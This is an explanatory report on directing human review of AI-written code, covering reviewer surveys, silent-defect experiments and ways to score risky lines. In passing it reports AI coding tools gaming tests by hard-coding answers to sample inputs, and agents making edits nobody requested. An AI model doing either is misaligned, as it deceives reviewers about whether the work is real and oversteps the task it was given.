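# Directing human review of AI-written code to the parts that matter

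## Why reviewers of AI-written code need help deciding where to look

In code review, someone other than the author reads new code before it becomes part of a product. Companies and open-source projects use it to catch faults and spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. AI systems now write much of the code that reaches reviewers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. Code can now arrive faster than people can read it carefully, so reviewers have to choose which parts to read closely. An interface can help by placing flags, which mark a word, line or region for the reviewer to check.

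### What a reviewer does

A programmer submits work for review as a *change*, a set of related edits that often spans several files. It is also called a diff or a pull request. One or more reviewers read the edited lines and comment on them. The programmer answers or revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another version.

Reviewing code involves more than finding mistakes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, describes reviewers working out what a change is for, weighing its risks and judging whether the tests are good enough evidence that it works. AI tools make code easier to produce, but they don't necessarily make any of this work easier. A generated change can come with a polished description and its own generated tests and still leave the reviewer unsure how it behaves in unusual cases or who will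 maintain it.

### How a model writes code

A language model produces code one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text before it. The software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A token's *generation probability* is the probability the model gave it at the step when it was drawn.

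Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues give an example in *HiLDe* (2025), which presents a coding assistant of the same name. A model is completing a line of code that hashes a password, or turns it into a scrambled string so that the database never holds the original. The model writes `sha256`, a common hashing function. Its other candidates include `md5`, which is weaker, `pbkdf2_hmac` and `scrypt`, which are stronger, and `hash`, which does not exist in that library. The probability the model gave `sha256`, say 0.7, is the generation probability. An ordinary coding assistant shows the programmer only `sha256`.

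Every token a model generates comes with a probability, but that probability is only a limited guide to where the model was unsure. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) that a new variable could have a dozen sensible names, so whichever one the model produces will have a low probability even though nothing is wrong with it. A model can also give a high probability to a function call that is common in its training data but unsuitable for the task, which is worse for a reviewer.

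### Completions and agents' changes

How much a person has to check depends on the kind of tool. An inline completion continues the text at the programmer's cursor, and newer versions also propose small rewrites nearby. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot's nearby rewrites cover a window from two lines before the cursor to five lines after it, though the system can also suggest edits farther away. The programmer usually has the surrounding code in mind and accepts or dismisses the suggestion immediately.

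An agent works from a task description. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) describes an agent mode in which Copilot itself selects the files to edit, proposes the edits and runs commands to complete the task. The reviewer may have watched none of this and may see the whole change at once, sometimes hundreds of lines.

Changes of hundreds of lines are the hard case for reviewers, but they aren't typical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had announced a goal of doubling output with AI. After the announcement, the median AI-authored change had 66 lines, against 41 for other changes. In open-source projects, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines per commit (a saved set of edits), against 28 for people. 34% of the agent's commits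 added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found no significant difference in size between agents' and people's pull requests, with medians of about 90 lines for both.

For comparison, *Small CLs*, Google's guide for its programmers, says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large. It also says that a 200-line change might be fine in one file but would not be if spread across 50. Most agents' changes would be short enough by this standard. Reviewers struggle with the large minority that are long or spread across many files, and with the number of changes waiting for review.

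### What reviewers report

According to the company's logs, the volume of changes grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026 while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. He and colleagues found no rise in the rate at which the company had to undo changes. That is somewhat reassuring, but the rate is a crude measure of quality.

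Public projects may be moving the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026) found that over half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but that by early 2026 the share was falling towards the roughly 14% normal for human-written changes. They also warn that some trends in such data reverse under different, equally defensible ways of counting.

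Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) give the broadest account from reviewers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at one large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 developers there between 29 July and 21 August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had been difficult over the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Keeping up was harder than before authors used AI for 56%, and easier for 22%. The survey also asked how often particular problems occurred and whether they had become more or less frequent since AI-assisted authoring began.

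| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

At this company, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of such use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, but the interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so this correlation is not evidence that AI review adds to the load. Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews.

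Their complaints about AI comments are a useful list for anyone designing flags. At least half the time, 54% found that the comments missed some important issues, 53% found them too wordy or complex, and 39% found them too numerous. Just as often, 46% worried that they had not looked closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

All of these figures are self-reported, and respondents made the comparisons with the past from memory. Nobody in the survey counted the lines in a change or the faults that a reviewer missed. About 9% of the people invited took part, and each comparison in the table is based on roughly 310 of them. The interview and survey results sometimes conflict. For example, interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, while survey respondents said this happened less than it used to. The logs from He and colleagues support the general finding of overload,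 but they come from a different company.

Many reviewers already choose which parts of a change to focus on. In the same survey, 57% of those asked about coping strategies said they do this, and a quarter of those asked how they use AI for review said they have it rank the parts of a change. Whether a tool chooses better than an unaided reviewer depends first on what it looks for.

### Three things a flag can point to

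A flag can mark a *likely error*, meaning code that probably needs correcting. It can mark a *critical decision*, where another plausible choice would considerably change the program's behaviour, security or efficiency. It can also mark a departure from what the developer asked for. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), which describes a review system at Meta, calls such departures *drift* and divides them into instructions the agent did not follow and edits nobody requested.

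Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that changes a user's password, enforces a minimum length and stores only a hash. The agent returns this:

```
1  def change_password(user, password):
2      if len(password) <= 12:
3          raise ValueError("Use at least 12 characters")
4      digest = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
5      user.password_hash = digest
6      user.sessions.clear()
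7      user.save()
```

Line 2 wrongly rejects a password of exactly 12 characters, which is long enough according to the message on line 3. The comparison should be `<`.

Line 4 works and would pass a test that stores a password and checks it. Using SHA-256 is still a critical decision, because it is so fast to compute that a thief with a copy of the database could try guesses very quickly. With `scrypt`, each guess would take much more computation.

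Line 6 logs the user out on every device. The code is sound and may be a good idea, but the developer did not ask for it and should know about it. Maddila and colleagues count an unrequested edit against the agent only if it is risky or clearly beyond the scope of the task, because some unrequested edits are improvements.

A tool would need different information to find each of these lines. It could find line 2 from the code alone. For line 4, it would need to compare the code with other ways of writing the same step, and for line 6, it would need the original request. Highlighting also works badly when drift takes the form of missing code. If the agent had left out the length check altogether, there would be no line to highlight.

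### Hits and false alarms

Suppose ten lines of code have faults on lines 2, 5 and 9, and a tool flags lines 2, 4, 5 and 7. The tool has found two of the three faults, so its *hit rate* (which many papers call recall) is 67%. The flags on lines 4 and 7 are *false alarms*, because those lines need no correction. Two of the four flags mark real faults, so the tool's *precision* is 50%.

Either number is easy to improve alone. A tool that flags all ten lines has a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 30%, but doesn't help the reviewer decide where to look. If it flags only line 2, its precision is perfect but it misses two of the three faults. The survey's complaint about missed issues concerns the hit rate, and its complaint about comments not worth leaving (42% met these at least half the time) concerns precision.

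Both measures need a list of the true faults, and that list is often imperfect. Maddila and colleagues built theirs from human reviewers' comments on past changes, so the tool would not be penalized for missing a fault that every reviewer had overlooked. The measures also suit errors better than decisions. If a reviewer checks line 4 of the password function and keeps SHA-256 for a good reason, the strict definition counts that flag as a false alarm, even though the line was worth checking.

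### The order of the work

Building such an interface starts with measuring what reviewers miss without help. Flagging faults that the tests already catch helps reviewers little, so the faults that pass the supplied tests matter more. In the experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could find such a defect only by inspecting the code carefully, reasoning about the requirements or running their own further tests.

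The next step is to give each token, line or region of code a score for how likely it is to be wrong, how much the choice matters, or how far it strays from the request. Almost every piece of code will score above zero, so the builder then has to limit the flags by setting a threshold or a fixed number per change. Too many flags take time to read and can also lead reviewers to ignore the tool. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees expected coworkers to ignore a review bot because its first versions had been so noisy.

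It makes sense only after that to decide whether to show flags as colour on a token, a mark beside a line or a ranked list of regions with reasons. The last step is to give reviewers code with known faults and compare those who see flags with those who do not. That comparison has to count the faults in unflagged lines separately, because flags may lead reviewers to read the rest of the code less carefully.

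## What reviewers catch and miss without guidance

The most direct evidence of what reviewers miss without flags comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 experiment on *silent defects* (errors the supplied tests do not reveal).

### An experiment with silent defects

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. Before submitting, they had to run and pass a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

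The researchers controlled what the agent wrote in each of the six tasks. In two, its code was correct. In two, it failed the checks and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw the results of their first-round solutions before starting the second.

They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a usable outcome. The rate varied greatly between tasks.

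| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Merged back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 |
| Build a roster for each class from check-ins | Left members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading in the log instead of the newest | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Kept the first request in the input instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
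| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Went back to treating `HIIT` and `hiit` as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Work out what each member owes | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The refund defect shows how faulty code can pass. The function was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code skipped refunds too. For a member with one approved charge of $40, the code returns the correct total, $40. It also returns the correct total if the member has a cancelled charge of $25 as well. But if the member has a refund of $40 instead of the cancelled charge, the correct total is zero and the code still returns $40.

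The supplied checks passed because none of them depended on subtracting a refund. Rerunning the example from the task description would not have exposed the fault, and neither would a sensible test of the rule about cancelled charges. To find it, a participant had to try a refund or notice that the code never subtracted one.

Almost everybody missed the fault in the class timetable. The code used `<=` instead of `<`, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 in the same room became a single booking. To find this fault, people had to think of testing back-to-back classes. The refund task named refunds as something to handle, which may have prompted people to test them. This is only a guess at why the rates differ so much, since the study did not test it and had about a dozen attempts at each task.

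### What participants did before accepting the code

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more to check the agent's work than run the required checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got and counted where the 43 unsuccessful ones stopped.

| How far the participant got | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
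| Examined a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect after finding it, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewing would catch more. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks (62%, versus 43% on the others), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

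Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

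Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A team of skilled senior engineers might do better than 39%, but each participant had only one short function to check, with its requirements a click away, which is much easier than reviewing a change that spans many files. The overall figure is evidence that people miss many such faults, but a builder should measure the rate again with their own reviewers and code.

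### Whether feedback helped

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51% in the second (18 of 35). They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds (92% and 91% of the time), but the share of attempts that examined a risk specific to the task rose from 50% to 63%. Participants recognised the defect in 31% of attempts in the first round and 54% in the second. After allowing for differences between tasks, only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

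It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the feedback, because every participant saw their results and there was no comparison group to show the effect of practice alone. The results also showed participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one said afterwards that this had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work seldom find out so quickly what they missed. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

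A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people had the tasks in that second order, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an occasional warning might not keep reviewers alert.

### Whether it helps to know that AI wrote the code

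Participants in that experiment knew they were checking an agent's work. An older paper, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether this knowledge makes a difference. The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs with code from GitHub Copilot. They had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make typical errors, and the code contained 12 bugs. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the bugs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half knew that Copilot had written the code.

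Participants who were told that the code came from an AI system fixed 58% of the bugs, and the others fixed 45%. With 14 people in each group, this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The informed group also reported more effort, and their gaze rested on the screen for longer (254 seconds per task, against 207). Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said they had never realised that the code came from an AI system.

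Some of the bugs were crude. One program gave lions feathers. In another, Copilot had hard-coded the answers to the sample inputs, so the program would pass the samples without solving the problem. One participant spent time wondering what the unexplained numbers meant before realising they were the sample answers.

Coding models have improved so much since then that these bugs are a poor guide to the faults in code today. Someone who has just given a task to an agent also knows where the code came from, although a colleague who reviews it later may not. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, tested the effect of the label alone by using only human-written code and presenting some of it as AI-generated. Its title suggests that the label made people take longer without making them look more critically. Telling reviewers that AI wrote a change is therefore unlikely to be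 enough. It gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't show them where to look, and even the informed participants in the 2024 study left 42% of the bugs unfixed.

### Security faults in working code

Insecure code often passes the tests the programmer runs. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) studied 47 people, again mostly students, on five programming tasks with security risks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without one. All 47 could search the web.

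People with the assistant were less likely to write a secure solution on four of the five tasks. For encrypting text, 21% of them wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of people without it. The figures were 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to files, and 36% and 50% for adding a record to a database. There was no large difference on the fifth task, which was in C. On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

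The file task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The assistant's code often just checked that the path began with `/safedir`. That check correctly accepts an ordinary file in the folder and rejects a path beginning with `/home`. But it also accepts `/safedir/../secrets`, which leads outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one level". A programmer who didn't know what the dots mean would have no reason to test a path like that.

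Participants' own tests could be just as misleading as supplied ones. On the signing task, one person received code that worked but was insecure, added a missing import, and submitted it after it passed some tests they wrote. Those tests only checked whether the code worked, so they didn't reveal that it was insecure.

The paper's well-known finding that AI assistance makes code less secure rests on weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. When the researchers controlled for participants' background, the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). No difference on any individual task was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

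Results from other experiments are more mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 58 students in which AI assistance increased critical security bugs by less than 10%, and another with 25 people in which it improved security only on harder problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox.

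Copilot helped developers write working code. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. However, nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot, even though they were told that security would count. None of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different site could intercept the traffic.

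Few developers realised that anything was wrong. They said their solution was insecure in 3 of the 44 tasks they did with Copilot and 8 of the 44 they did without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the rates of particular mistakes will have changed. Still, professionals failed to notice security faults with or without an assistant, which makes it harder to blame the assistant for the overconfidence that concerned Perry and colleagues.

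Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and added 42% of the missing name checks, but it neither fixed nor mentioned several protections missing from the Gmail programs. A simple request would therefore have removed some of the faults.

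*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observations of them coding with AI assistants, found that they now think about security more when reviewing code than when writing it, which makes the review more important. A reviewer who sees only the finished code may not know that a safer option existed. Anaya González and colleagues tried to address this problem in their security experiment with HiLDe.

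### What developers say they do

Surveys and interviews cover a wider range of work than these experiments, but they record what people say about their reviewing. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

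About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents generate. Half also agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. When asked how they check code, 63% said they compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the edits, and only 38% rely on automated tests.

Wu and colleagues also asked about the actions an agent requests permission for while it works, such as running a command or opening a file containing passwords. Among developers who said they review code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. An action can delete data or expose a secret without changing the code, so highlighting parts of the finished code would not reveal the action.

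Developers described their shortcuts in more detail to Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced users of agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The report, published in June 2026, describes four rules of thumb for reviewing an agent's finished work:

- Developers read the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it.
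- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything that looks odd.
- They trust the agent when the language or library is new to them.

Not everyone worked this way all the time. One developer read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system. Another had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Someone so new to a language may not be able to tell whether the code is right, even after reading all of it.

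Interviewees also said that when they asked an agent to fix one problem, it might change other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again. This repeated work makes shortcuts tempting. The interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks, but agents have taken on much longer ones since mid-2025, so the pressure to take shortcuts has probably grown, although these interviews can't show that.

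What people report doing doesn't show whether it works, because a person can honestly report comparing code with the requirements without having tried the one case that fails. In the survey, 63% said they compare code with the requirements. In the silent-defect experiment, participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 of 71 attempts (56%), but the defect was fixed in only 26 of those 40. The two percentages come from different people and different questions, so their similarity means little.

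### Why people miss these errors

The faults people miss most often are in code that runs and gives the right answer for ordinary inputs. Some appear only in particular cases, such as two classes that meet at 10:00, a log with its entries out of order, or a member who attends two classes. Others are missing protections, such as the check on a server's name, and the program works without them until somebody attacks it.

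Participants in the silent-defect experiment stopped at the required checks in only 6 of the 43 misses. In 28 others, they checked further but never examined the part that was wrong. No tool had pointed them towards other lines, so these misses can't be due to *anchoring*, a reviewer's tendency to look where a tool points and neglect the rest.

People probably stopped checking partly because the tests had passed. One participant reported assuming the solution was correct once their test cases and the required checks had passed. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because the tests always passed when there was a silent defect. Someone who reruns the supplied example and then hands over the code may trust the tests too much, or may have run out of ideas for what else to try.

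Difficulty understanding the code is easier to isolate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were right. An *assertion* is a line of code that states something that should be true and raises an error if it is not. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion about its result, so they knew exactly which line to examine.

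They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates, so `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` should give `[1]`. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list and expected `[1, 1]`, so a correct function would fail it. Ten other programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description. They can miss a mistake this way when every part sounds right.

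Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones and raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. People may do better with ordinary code, because assertions pack a lot of logic into one line. Still, the experiment shows that directing someone to the right line is sometimes not enough, and that a poor explanation beside it can do harm.

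The immediate cause of most misses in the silent-defect experiment was that people checked the wrong things. A flag on the `<=` in the timetable code might have led more of them to test a class that starts exactly when another ends. It would have helped less in the nine attempts where participants already had evidence of the defect but either did not recognise it or could not fix it. Reviewers often lack the knowledge needed to spot security faults, so a flag for one would have to explain what could go wrong.

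## Estimating which tokens and lines are likely to be wrong

To flag a mistake such as the `<=` in the timetable code, a tool needs to estimate how likely each token or line is to need correction. The five main ways to do this are to use the model's own generation probabilities, compare several versions of the same code, ask a model for a probability for each line, train a small classifier on a model's internal states, and train a predictor on the edits that programmers make.

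Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, compared all of these except the predictor trained on edits. One of their examples is a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right and moves any that fall off the end back to the front. If the shift is larger than the number of digits, the function should return the digits in reverse order. This is a compact version with the mistake that OpenAI's GPT-4o made:

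```
1  def circular_shift(x, shift):
2      digits = str(x)
3      if shift >= len(digits):
4          return digits[::-1]
5      return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]
```

The `>=` on line 3 should be `>`. Shifting the two digits of 12 by two places brings them back to where they started, so the answer should be `12`, but this code returns `21`.

### Generation probability

This score requires no extra model runs if the software keeps the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Gros and Devanbu scored each line by the lowest probability among its tokens. If the model gave `>=` a probability of 0.6 and every other token on line 3 more than 0.9, the line would score 0.6.

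Vasconcelos and colleagues pointed out that a model can assign a low probability to a harmless choice of name and a high probability to a common but unsuitable call. The variable on line 2 could also have been named `s`, `text` or `num_str`. If the model divides its probability evenly among these three names and the current one, each gets 0.25, and line 2 looks much riskier than line 3, which contains the mistake.

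A mistake can also lie in the whole approach, with no single improbable token. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs for a task that required comparing every pair of items in a list. One program compared only neighbouring items and failed its tests, but its tokens were about as probable, on average, as those of the correct program.

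They then tested four small open models on a larger scale. On HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, the average generation probability of passing programs was only about 0.01 higher than that of failing ones. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries, two of the four models gave failing programs higher average probabilities than passing ones. CodeLlama's failing programs averaged 0.956 and its passing programs 0.943. Looking only at the least probable tenth of each program's tokens did not help, because CodeLlama's failing programs had higher probabilities there too.

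The score is sometimes informative. On MBPP+, another set of short exercises, 46% of all CodeLlama's programs passed, compared with 66% of the tenth with the highest average probability. On BigCodeBench, none of the top-scoring tenth passed. Testing the score only on the easier exercises would give a badly mistaken idea of how it performs on library code.

In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) found that a classifier predicted whether a program was correct slightly better from tokens where one candidate was clearly the most likely than from tokens where many were plausible. Klassert suggests that many of the uncertain tokens are "ambiguous but harmless decisions".

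### Comparing several versions

A tool can also generate the same code several times and check which parts change. Gros and Devanbu first had the model write each function at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes it choose the most probable token at every step. They then generated five more versions at a temperature of 0.8, at which the model sometimes chooses less probable tokens. They used a standard text-comparison program to find which of the original tokens remained in each version. A token's score is the fraction of the five versions in which it remains, so a `>=` that appears in the same place in three of them scores 0.6. A line's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

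This method needs only the text of the code, so it works without access to the model's probabilities. It requires five extra generations, which can run in parallel. Harmless variation still lowers scores, because a version that renames `digits` differs from the original wherever the name occurs. If the model makes the same mistake in all six versions, the faulty token gets a perfect score.

R-U-SURE, a system from Google, also compares versions, but it chooses its marks by estimating which ones would help the programmer most. Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, sampled 31 completions for each partly written file. They took the most probable one as the suggestion to show and treated all 31 as guesses at what the programmer might want to write. For each guess, the system calculates how useful the suggestion would be to someone who wanted that version. This *utility* depends on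 what happens to each token and whether it carries an "unsure" mark:

| Token | The programmer keeps it | The programmer deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | +1 | −1 |
| Marked unsure | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Marking a correct token makes it a little less useful, because the programmer stops to check it, but marking a wrong token makes it much less harmful. The values 0.7 and 0.3 for marked tokens come from an illustration in the paper, and the builder can change them.

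Suppose the suggestion contains `timeout=30`, and the value `30` appears in four of ten guesses. Its average utility is (4 × 1 − 6 × 1) / 10 = −0.2 without a mark and (4 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.1 with one, so the system should mark it. The name `timeout` appears in nine of the ten guesses. Its average utility is 0.8 without a mark and 0.6 with one, so the system should leave it unmarked. With these utility values, a mark is worthwhile on any token that appears in fewer than 70% of the guesses.

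The full calculation is harder because the tokens a programmer would keep depend on how the suggestion and the guess are aligned. R-U-SURE first finds the best marks for each guess separately, then adjusts the 31 solutions until they agree on one set of marks. If they don't agree, it uses an approximation. It also matches code by its grammatical structure and subtracts a small amount for each separate edit, which favours marks that cover whole expressions. It can also mark the gap between two tokens where code may be missing.

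Johnson and colleagues tested R-U-SURE on 45,000 examples made from existing Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python files. They compared its marks with the places where the suggestion differed from the code in the real file. R-U-SURE scored 72 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and hit rate. Marking every token below a set generation probability scored 64 at best, partly because later tokens can be very probable after an unlikely one, so a rule based on each token's probability misses them.

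However, with the rewards used in that test, R-U-SURE's average utility was 84.4, only slightly higher than the 81.8 for marking as much of the code as possible. The test also counted any difference from the original file as an edit, even if the suggestion would have worked just as well. Calculating the marks took between one second and one minute, which is slow for a completion at the cursor. Johnson and colleagues say they trained a faster model to imitate the system with comparable accuracy.

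### Asking a model for a probability per line

A tool can send the finished code back to a model and ask how likely each line is to be correct. Gros and Devanbu prompted a model with the code and a list of its lines, and asked for one number between 0 and 1 for each line. They let the model write out its reasoning first.

This takes one more request to the model. GPT-4o's answers averaged 432 tokens, often longer than the function they were about. About 96% of the answers contained a usable list of the right length. For the rest, the researchers gave every line the average rate for that set of problems. The request can't start until the code is complete, so an interface might show the code first and add the flags a few seconds later.

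### Training a probe on internal states

While a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which represent the token and the text before it. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, in this case whether the code needs correcting. The probe that Gros and Devanbu used works as follows:

1. A language model reads the code, and the software saves a hidden state for each token from a layer about halfway through the model.
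2. The probe reduces each hidden state to 32 numbers.
3. To score a line, it takes the largest value in each of the 32 positions across the line's tokens.
4. It turns those 32 values into one probability.

The model that reads the code does not have to be the one that wrote it. The researchers used open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family to score code from GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public. The smaller model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it can run on an ordinary computer.

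Scoring code takes little work once the probe is trained. Training it takes more, because it requires programs whose faulty tokens and lines are already labelled. Gros and Devanbu used more than a thousand such programs.

### Learning from programmers' edits

An edit model predicts which tokens in generated code a programmer will probably change or delete. It learns from earlier pairs of generated code and the programmer's final version, with the changed or deleted tokens labeled. Vasconcelos and colleagues trained a separate edit model for each coding problem, and programmers preferred the resulting highlights to ones based on generation probability.

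Most of the effort goes into collecting the edits, though a company whose programmers already use an AI assistant may have plenty. Edits are imperfect labels, because people make some of them for reasons of taste rather than to correct a fault, and they leave in faults they don't notice. Participants in the silent-defect experiment left 61% of the defects unfixed, so an edit model trained on their work would have learned to treat most of the faulty lines as correct.

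### How Gros and Devanbu labelled the faulty lines

To test a score, researchers need to know which lines are wrong. Gros and Devanbu identified them with tests and automatic repairs rather than relying on reviewers. They took 1,775 programming problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench (harder algorithmic puzzles), and RepoCod (functions from popular GitHub projects). GPT-4o wrote a solution to each problem, and 46% of the solutions passed the tests.

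The researchers then asked two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, to repair each failing program with as few changes as possible. They gave the models details of the failed tests and a correct solution if there was one. They kept the smallest repair that passed every test, which they call a minimal patch.

A token counts as faulty if the patch changes it, removes it, or inserts new code just before it. The last case marks where code was missing. A line is faulty if any of its tokens is. In the digit-shifting function, the patch replaces `>=` with `>`, so line 3 is faulty and the other four lines are not.

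These labels are only approximate. The researchers discarded 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failing programs because those programs had neither a working repair nor a correct solution to compare with. Almost all of them were LiveCodeBench puzzles, so the labels leave out the hardest failures. The patches were not always small, and those written by the repair models changed an average of 39% of the tokens in a program.

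The labels for the GitHub functions are the weakest. The repair models found no patch for 84 of the 149 faulty functions, and in those functions the researchers labelled every difference from the project's own code as a fault. This marked 64% of the tokens on average. Many of the marked tokens may differ from the original without being wrong.

### Measuring how good the scores are

A useful risk score should rank faulty lines above correct ones. Researchers often measure this with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty line gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

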